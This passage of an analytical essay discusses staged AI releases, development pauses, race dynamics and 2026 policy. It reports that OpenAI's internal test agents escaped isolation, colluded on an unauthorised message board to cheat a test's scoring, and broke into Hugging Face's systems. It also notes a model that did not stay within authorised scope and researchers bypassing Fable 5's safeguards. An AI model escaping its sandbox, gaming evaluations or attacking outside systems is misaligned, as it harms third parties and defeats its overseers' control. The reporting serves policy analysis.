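The fourfold jump depends on hardware improving just as quickly during the pause. But AI developers are among the biggest customers for advanced chips, and a ban on training would cut the orders that pay for better ones. Jeffrey Heninger's survey for AI Impacts, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, notes that some AI chips have no other market.

The adaptation model gives a rough estimate of how much slower hardware progress would have to be for a pause to help. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 20 points of capability, a system with twice the computing power of the last has come out every year for a long time, and *k* is 0.5 a year. The adaptation gap then peaks at about 51 points after each release and falls to 31 before the next. During a two-year pause it falls to about 19. If hardware grows fourfold in that time, the next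 system adds 40 points and the gap peaks at 59, somewhat higher than without the pause. If hardware grows less than about threefold, the peak is lower than without the pause.

Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend that stopped for an outside reason and then caught up quickly. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, which then rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend. Optical cables fit the pattern of a pause and catch-up better, but their pause had a technical cause, since the next design needed three changes at once.

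Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because governments seldom end a ban completely. In 1974 biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A year later they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt. A ban can also drive away investors and skilled workers, who may not come back when it ends. He therefore expects AI progress after a pause to resume at about the old rate or more slowly, though he still considers an overhang plausible.

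His survey is better evidence that overhangs are not the normal result than that they are impossible. Very few of his cases involved a pause imposed from outside while the main input kept improving. Nobody had much reason to build faster cars during or after the war, whereas AI companies would have strong reasons to use their new chips as soon as a ban ended.

A ban on releases but not on training would more certainly create an overhang. If companies kept training stronger models but stopped selling them, the next public model would contain all the progress made since the last one, whether or not hardware improved.

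### How a release speeds up a race

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks Google's management reportedly declared a "code red". Microsoft announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and in February Google and Microsoft presented rival chatbots on consecutive days. In March Anthropic followed with Claude, and the Chinese company Baidu with Ernie Bot. In April Google merged its two main AI laboratories.

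Defenders of the release can reply that these companies were already building such systems. Google had presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, and Meta had put a chatbot online in August 2022. Anthropic had trained an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. So rivals probably learned little from ChatGPT about how to build a chatbot, but they did learn how many people wanted one, which changed how soon they released their own and how much they spent on the next.

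Successful releases also attract investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, the largest such sale in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). It could hardly have raised that much if it had released nothing.

The effect on a staged plan depends on how much each release speeds up the next. Suppose *k* is 0.5 and a developer plans ten steps of 10 points each, a year apart.

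| Each release shortens the next interval by | Time from first to last release | Last interval | Largest adaptation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 years | 12 months | 25 |
| 10% | 6.1 years | 5 months | 40 |
| 30% | 3.2 years | 3 weeks | 69 |

All three peaks are below the 100 points of a single jump, so steps still help adaptation even in a race. But the shortest intervals come at the end, when the systems are strongest and mistakes do the most harm. A developer that judged the plan by its first few releases would notice little wrong. With the 30 percent effect, the first interval lasts a year and the second more than eight months.

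OpenAI foresaw part of this problem in 2023, when it wrote that projects close to AGI might need to slow down together at critical moments and that the most advanced ones might have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. In his Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that keeps pumping oil but promises to act responsibly once climate change becomes a crisis. He feared that such a company would keep waiting for a final proof that never came. The plan does have this weakness, since OpenAI had not specified what would make it change course.

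Anthropic, founded by people who had left OpenAI, has the same difficulty. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing that safe practices are compatible with success. He asks new employees who joined because of a particular safety practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then take more interest in it. But he admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current standards are far too low. Amodei also says that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in first place, which weakens the safety case for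 trying to lead.

### Progress inside the company

Releasing a system to the public in steps does not make its internal deployment, the developer's own use of it inside the company, gradual. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI had never intended to release caused harm outside the company.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with weaker safeguards than on its public products. It had meant its agents, copies of the models that each work on a task, to stay isolated from one another and from the internet, but by 8 July they had found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible.

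METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity.

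Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day. It announced this on 21 July, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports. The agents had obtained some private data, but OpenAI said its customers' data and its products were unaffected. The company locked away the research model's weights, delayed some of its most advanced training runs and called the incident a "warning shot".

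In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had failed to act on several such signs. METR and Redwood independently examined what the agents did, but they looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover its safeguards or its response. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's account of why nobody stopped the agents.

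Nobody at OpenAI decided to release this model, yet its agents used it on people outside the company. The usual stages of a public launch offered no protection because they begin only when a company wants to offer a model to customers. Rules to prevent such an accident would have to cover training and internal tests.

Internal use can also widen the gap between what a developer has and what the public has seen. Suppose a company's best internal model is always six months ahead of its best public one. If capability grows by 20 points a year, the public is 10 points behind. If progress inside the company doubles, the same six-month lead puts the public 20 points behind. Each public release would also be twice as large a step if the company kept the same release schedule.

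### How much AI speeds up AI research

Such an acceleration could come from using AI to develop better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Claude now writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress.

The two findings are compatible because writing code is only part of the work. Researchers also choose experiments, wait for computers to run them and decide what the results mean. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of the time needed for an advance, and AI makes it five times as fast. The whole process then takes 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 of the original time, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the process would be only about 1.7 times as fast. To double the overall pace, AI would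 have to halve the total time, which would require speeding up the other tasks too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build its successors. An acceleration of 1.5 times would fit both this statement and Anthropic's finding, although "drastically" suggests more. The share of code that AI writes does not show how much development has sped up, because a company could have AI write all its code and still spend most of its time waiting for experiments.

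As of late November, Amodei still thought that AI could not build its own successor without human involvement, but that it might be able to soon. If he is right, a company could develop several generations of models before the public saw any of them. The next model it released might then differ so much from the previous public one that the lessons of earlier releases no longer applied.

### Proposals to slow development itself

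If staged release cannot control what happens inside companies, the alternative is to pace development directly. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators checking that they had done so, but he did not ask for a halt.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could have learned little from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn from the ways current models misbehave, and he believes an extra year or two of work on them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Altman's preference for short timelines rested on similar reasoning, because he also placed more value on time spent with advanced systems.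 If the critical period has begun, anyone who rejected an early pause because time would be more valuable later now has a reason to support slowing down.

The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei that it had. He warned that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his plan, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek an agreement that included China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Competition law might forbid companies to agree on a slower pace, so Amodei wants governments to grant limited exemptions, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*.

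Altman said something similar in early September, telling Axios in *Sam Altman's sobering siren* that OpenAI would from then on be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". Later that month the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a leading developer can stop for a while, but OpenAI complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards.

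On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of training. He said no incident had caused the delay, and that it would last longer if security had not improved enough by January. The company also suspended the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. UA.News reports that smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees into safety, security and related work.

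A six-week delay creates almost no overhang. If the available computing power doubles every year, it grows by about 8 percent in six weeks. The research that continues during the delay probably matters more.

### A waiting period between generations

Anthropic now also waits 14 days before it lets a newly trained model that advances the frontier help with research on future models. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days and lets a qualified agency extend it. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

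The rule would matter most if AI came to do nearly all the research. If each new model could build its successor in 30 days, there would be about 12 generations a year without a wait, eight with a 14-day wait and three with a 90-day wait. However fast the models became, a 14-day wait would limit them to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait to about four. The wait would give people time to study each model before it helped to build the next.

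A waiting period limits how often steps come, not how large they are. Older models could also continue the research during the wait, so the real limit would be looser than these numbers imply. Another of Amodei's proposals, reported in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, would address the size of the steps by letting regulators block the training or use of models above certain capability levels until their safeguards were good enough.

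Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Society could relax these limits as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend mainly on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and began publishing its own figures.

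Perplexity changes smoothly, so regulators could set thresholds in advance. But it mostly measures what a model gains in pretraining. Later training can make a model much better at pursuing a goal without making it better at predicting text. Perplexity also doesn't measure how many agents are running, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dangerous partly because there were hundreds of them. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity, and those would have to detect the changes it misses.

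### The opposition to slowing down

Some critics object to the people who would enforce a slowdown. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argued that Amodei had thought hard about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expected large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker. The concern about newcomers is reasonable, though rules that apply only to the most expensive models would not affect most small companies.

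Not all competitors have slowed down. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could use up about half of a three-month lead for Anthropic. A company with that lead can absorb such a delay once or twice, but it would lose its lead if it delayed every model.

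The same difficulty exists between countries. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he hopes for would use up that lead unless China slowed down too or the United States found ways to hold it back. He favours tighter chip export controls, and he rejects a complete pause because an authoritarian state might then build the most powerful AI first. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says and that the risk from China can be managed. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country.

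A shared slowdown would also require companies and governments to check that others were keeping to it. The embedded evaluators are meant to do this within companies, but thezvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given them the full access an employee has, largely to protect trade secrets. An evaluator who cannot see a company's most valuable research may be unable to tell how quickly that research is advancing.

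## AI models released in steps, 2019 to 2026

Outsiders cannot see a company's research, so they have to judge its progress mostly by what it releases. Between 2019 and 2026, AI developers tried several ways of releasing models in steps. Some held back larger versions, and others gave a few users access first. In 2026 the US government began to influence which users got early access.

### GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The version with 124 million parameters, or adjustable values, came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or flood social media with abuse. MIT Technology Review (2019) reported that some AI researchers called the delay a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt.

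Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and that those people knew little about machine learning. Discussion had declined by mid-May, and OpenAI concluded that press coverage of the launch had prompted most of it. OpenAI also acknowledged that this monitoring could not rule out misuse by states or skilled criminals, who do not plan in public.

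OpenAI also gave four research groups access to versions of GPT-2 it had not yet released. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the largest model. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and found that it could produce propaganda for each. None of this research required a public release, unlike the forum monitoring.

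OpenAI also built a program that recognised text from the largest model with about 95 percent accuracy, but did not consider it reliable enough to use alone. If one post in a hundred on a website came from GPT-2, 10,000 posts would include 100 written by the model and 9,900 written by people. A detector that was right about 95 percent of the time for both kinds would flag 95 of the machine-written posts and 495 of the human ones, so about five flags in six would be wrong.

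By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich decided not to publish his copy after talking to researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still finished its schedule, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. By then, withholding the largest version protected almost nobody, though the delay might have achieved even less if Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had not adopted similar plans.

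### Whether the caution was excessive

OpenAI later called its handling of GPT-2 "outsized caution" and said the cause was that it had expected AGI to arrive suddenly. By 2025 it saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness", and argued that releasing each system therefore helps safety.

According to Fortune (2025), Brundage, who took part in the decisions about GPT-2, replied that its release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had shared lessons at each step.

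The absence of visible misuse does not show whether OpenAI was too cautious, because OpenAI could not have known about it in February 2019 and learned of it by releasing the smaller models and watching. A wave of fake reviews or spam would have been unpleasant but repairable, and Gans's analysis of learning from use favours early release when a developer can tolerate the failures. However, OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2's weights if it had been wrong.

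The dispute matters for stronger models because it is about who must produce evidence. If caution has to be justified, developers will release each model unless someone can show it is dangerous, and evidence that a new capability is dangerous may not exist until after release.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI gave selected developers access to GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large as GPT-2, in June 2020. In November 2021 it opened access to anyone in a supported country who signed up. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The model behind ChatGPT came from the improved GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been using closely related models for months. OpenAI had trained the new version for conversation and put it on a free website. ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

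This release was only slightly more capable than earlier ones, but it greatly widened access. The earlier releases had prepared programmers and researchers, but most people had never tried a language model. Schools had to deal with machine-written homework almost at once, although students could in principle have been using GPT-3 for a year.

The launch of ChatGPT supports Altman's claim that gradual release alarms people in time, because the public learned what language models could do while they were still fairly weak. But it also surprised people, which he had hoped a series of releases would avoid, and it helped start the race among OpenAI's competitors. OpenAI called the launch a "Rorschach test" because people who expected sudden progress saw it as a setback for safety, while people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

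While the public was getting used to ChatGPT, OpenAI was already testing its much stronger successor, GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 after waiting more than six months to deploy it, so it must have had a version by mid-September 2022. It used the delay to study the model's capabilities and risks, but the public learned nothing about the model in that time.

### Mythos Preview and the repair of software

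On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described the model on his blog as general-purpose and similar to Claude Opus 4.6. He wrote that Anthropic thought it was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software could use it to search their own code for flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

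The model had already found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash computers over a network. The developers fixed it, but 99 percent of the serious flaws the model had found were still unfixed at launch, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model rated 6,202 flaws in these projects as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

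Maintainers repaired flaws far more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 percent. Many of the reports were recent, and the industry normally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Anthropic may also have missed some unannounced patches. But several maintainers said they had too little capacity, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

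Companies that owned their code did better. In three weeks, customers of another Anthropic product used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Early access therefore helped most where the organisation that found a flaw could also fix it. Elsewhere, a longer delay before public release would have helped only if maintainers had also received more staff or money.

The second step came on 2 June, when Anthropic expanded the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted that many competitors would have equally capable models within six to 12 months, and that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced defensive tools. The programme had reached only about 200 organisations,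 though a repair to widely used software also protects everyone who installs the update.

### The executive order of June 2026

On the day of that expansion, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to such models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", with the help of classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with the government.

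Participation is voluntary, and the order does not empower the government to require a licence. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The government argues that early access lets officials identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model is widely used. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including the restricted models where appropriate. A new clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, which addresses the overload among maintainers more directly than early access does.

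Thirty days is less than the 43 that organisations typically took to complete a patch in Verizon's data. More importantly, the 30 days come before the trusted partners receive the model. The order sets no minimum interval between their access and public release, so a developer could comply and still leave most defenders no time.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched two versions of one new model around 9 June, the date of their system card. Claude Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that blocked most hacking requests, while Claude Mythos 5 was released to selected users without some of those safeguards. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that, to its knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It later said that its own staff, outside testers and the US and British governments had spent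 thousands of hours before launch trying to get around Fable's safeguards.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

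In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal. It argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic thought that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

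Two weeks later the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In the meantime Anthropic had trained a better filter to block the technique from the Amazon report. CyberScoop reported that the company expected the filter to also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so it made the model less useful to defenders.

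The version with fewer safeguards came back first because the government had approved its users. Fable 5 was open to almost anyone, so its safety depended on its safeguards. Developers can limit the danger of a release by choosing the users or by restricting the model. The order in which the two versions returned suggests that officials trusted the first method more.

The episode also confirms that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. That is useful if a serious fault appears, but in this case hundreds of millions of people lost access to Fable 5 over a fault that Anthropic considered trivial. Christopher Padilla, a former official in charge of export controls, said the affair illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Companies may also become less willing to tell a government about problems if it withdraws models without explaining its threshold.

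### GPT-5.6 and the choice of first users

On 26 June OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three versions, the strongest being Sol. At the US government's request, the release began with about 20 government-approved partners, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. All the partners were based in the United States, but their employees abroad could also use the model. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Altman told his staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after introducing it.

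OpenAI agreed to the limited preview as the quickest route to a wide release, but it objected to making this the normal procedure because it believed this would keep the best tools from the cyber defenders, developers and foreign partners who need them. Altman called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but said he disliked the government picking the customers, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*.

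The objection about defenders is strong, because an attacker needs only one unprotected target and a group of 20 partners cannot include many of the likely targets. But it applies equally to any small first group, including one that a company picks itself. A longer delay also harms defenders less if attackers have no comparable model. Anthropic estimated that competitors would take months to match Mythos Preview, so a two-week wait was unlikely to leave many defenders facing better-equipped attackers.

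The complaint about who chooses the first users is harder to answer. The White House had said little about which models it would review, according to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, and it was fighting Anthropic in two lawsuits. A government in that position can favour some companies or customers without admitting it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the first users. An independent board would widen the range of uses that testers explored, and testers could publish unflattering results without fear of losing access.

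A group of 20 can also miss many faults. Suppose a fault would show up at one organisation in 50 during the preview. The chance that at least one of 20 partners meets it is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. With the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, it would be about 98 percent. Thirteen days is also short, because Solaiman found that substantial research on a system's social effects generally takes several weeks, months or sometimes years. No preview of GPT-5.6 could have tested the internal model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, which began two days after the public release.

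### GPT-6 Astra and the model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in steps, holding back some functions longer than others. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and planned to widen that group over time.

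OpenAI had already written in 2025 that it might one day give risky models only to trusted users, or release only the tools an AI had developed, not the AI itself.

Splitting a release by function partly answers OpenAI's objection to the preview of GPT-5.6, because ordinary users do not have to wait while defenders test the dangerous abilities. But the public model still contains those abilities. Anyone who gets around the refusals can use them, as the Amazon researchers partly did with Fable 5, and anyone who stole the weights could try to remove the refusals.

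OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. Reuters reported this on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. Judging by its version number, the model was probably a modest update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had considered fit for release less than four weeks earlier. Approving GPT-6 Astra therefore did not remove the need to test its successor, and in this case the tests stopped a planned release. Shelving a model keeps it from customers, but not necessarily from the company's own researchers.

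### How long the steps lasted

| Model | What grew | Steps | Time between steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Strength | Four sizes, in February, May, August and November 2019 | About three months |
| GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Access and number | Selected developers in June 2020; open sign-up in November 2021; free chatbot on 30 November 2022 | 17 months, then 12 months |
| GPT-4 | Nothing in public before release | Release on 14 March 2023 | More than six months of internal testing |
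| Claude Mythos Preview | Number | About 50 organisations on 7 April 2026; about 150 more on 2 June | Eight weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | Access | Public around 9 June 2026; withdrawn on 12 June; restored on 1 July | Three days, then 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Access | About 20 partners on 26 June 2026; public on 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access, by function | Selected organisations on 3 September 2026; paying users soon after; full hacking functions still restricted | Days for most functions |
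| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nothing | Planned for October 2026; shelved in September | No release |

Between 2019 and 2026, the delay before the public got a company's strongest model fell from months to days, although the models had become far more capable. At the invented adaptation speed used earlier, 0.5 a year, society would close about 12 percent of a gap in three months, 7 percent in eight weeks and 2 percent in 13 days. People would have to adapt seven times as fast for 13 days to help as much as the three months between versions of GPT-2.

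Some defenders have probably sped up. A software company with a strong model can find and repair flaws much faster than it could in 2019, as Mozilla has done. Volunteer maintainers, schools and courts have sped up far less, and most of them had no access during the short previews.

New generations also arrive quickly. The public release of GPT-5.6 and the first release of GPT-6 Astra were eight weeks apart, with GPT-6.1 planned for the following month. A fault that takes three months to appear would show up only after the next model had replaced the faulty one. In some drug trials, by contrast, researchers must finish reviewing one dose before they give the next.

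### Whether the steps are small

A short interval between releases matters less if each model is only slightly stronger than the last. AI has advanced roughly this way by the broadest measure, Epoch AI's combined score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch has measured since 2024. At this pace, two models released eight weeks apart differ by about 2.5 points on average.

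By contrast, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half in less than six months. In this test a model has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar small games without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5 percent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on 3 September under the conditions that the foundation uses to compare models. About half of the rise came in the six weeks between those two results.

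Both results can be true because an average can rise steadily even when each of its parts jumps suddenly. Suppose an index averages 40 skills, and each release takes two of them from 0 to 100. The index then rises by 5 points with each release. Epoch's calculation is more elaborate than a plain average, but combining many tests smooths the result in a similar way.

A skill can also jump even when the abilities behind it improve gradually. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps. If a model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and cannot recover from a failure, it completes the whole attack about 3 percent of the time (0.9^32). If it succeeds at each step 98 percent of the time, it completes the attack about 52 percent of the time.

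People who measured only complete attacks would be surprised by a change that people who measured single steps would have seen coming. Developers can therefore reduce the surprise by tracking partial success, as AISI does when it records how far a model gets. But defenders have to worry about complete attacks, so they still face a sudden jump even if its causes were gradual.

Mozilla's experience suggests that AI models became much better at hacking between two releases in early 2026. Mythos Preview, released in April, found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6, released in February. The comparison is imperfect because Mozilla examined different versions of the browser and may have put more effort into the second search. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from beginning to end.

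The risk of a decisive event depends more on the largest adaptation gap in a dangerous skill than on average progress. If defenders prepare for 2.5 points of general progress and hacking ability jumps far ahead, they face something close to a sudden release in that one skill. This is why Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview makes sense, even though Willison found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in other respects. A rule that slowed releases only when a model's average score rose sharply would not have slowed this one.

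The software around a model can change the size of a step too. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and the same model scored 99.9 percent that day with features designed by OpenAI to help it manage the information it is working with. Users also build such tools after a release and keep improving them, so a model can become considerably more capable without a new release. Tests before launch may therefore underestimate what people can do with it a few months later.
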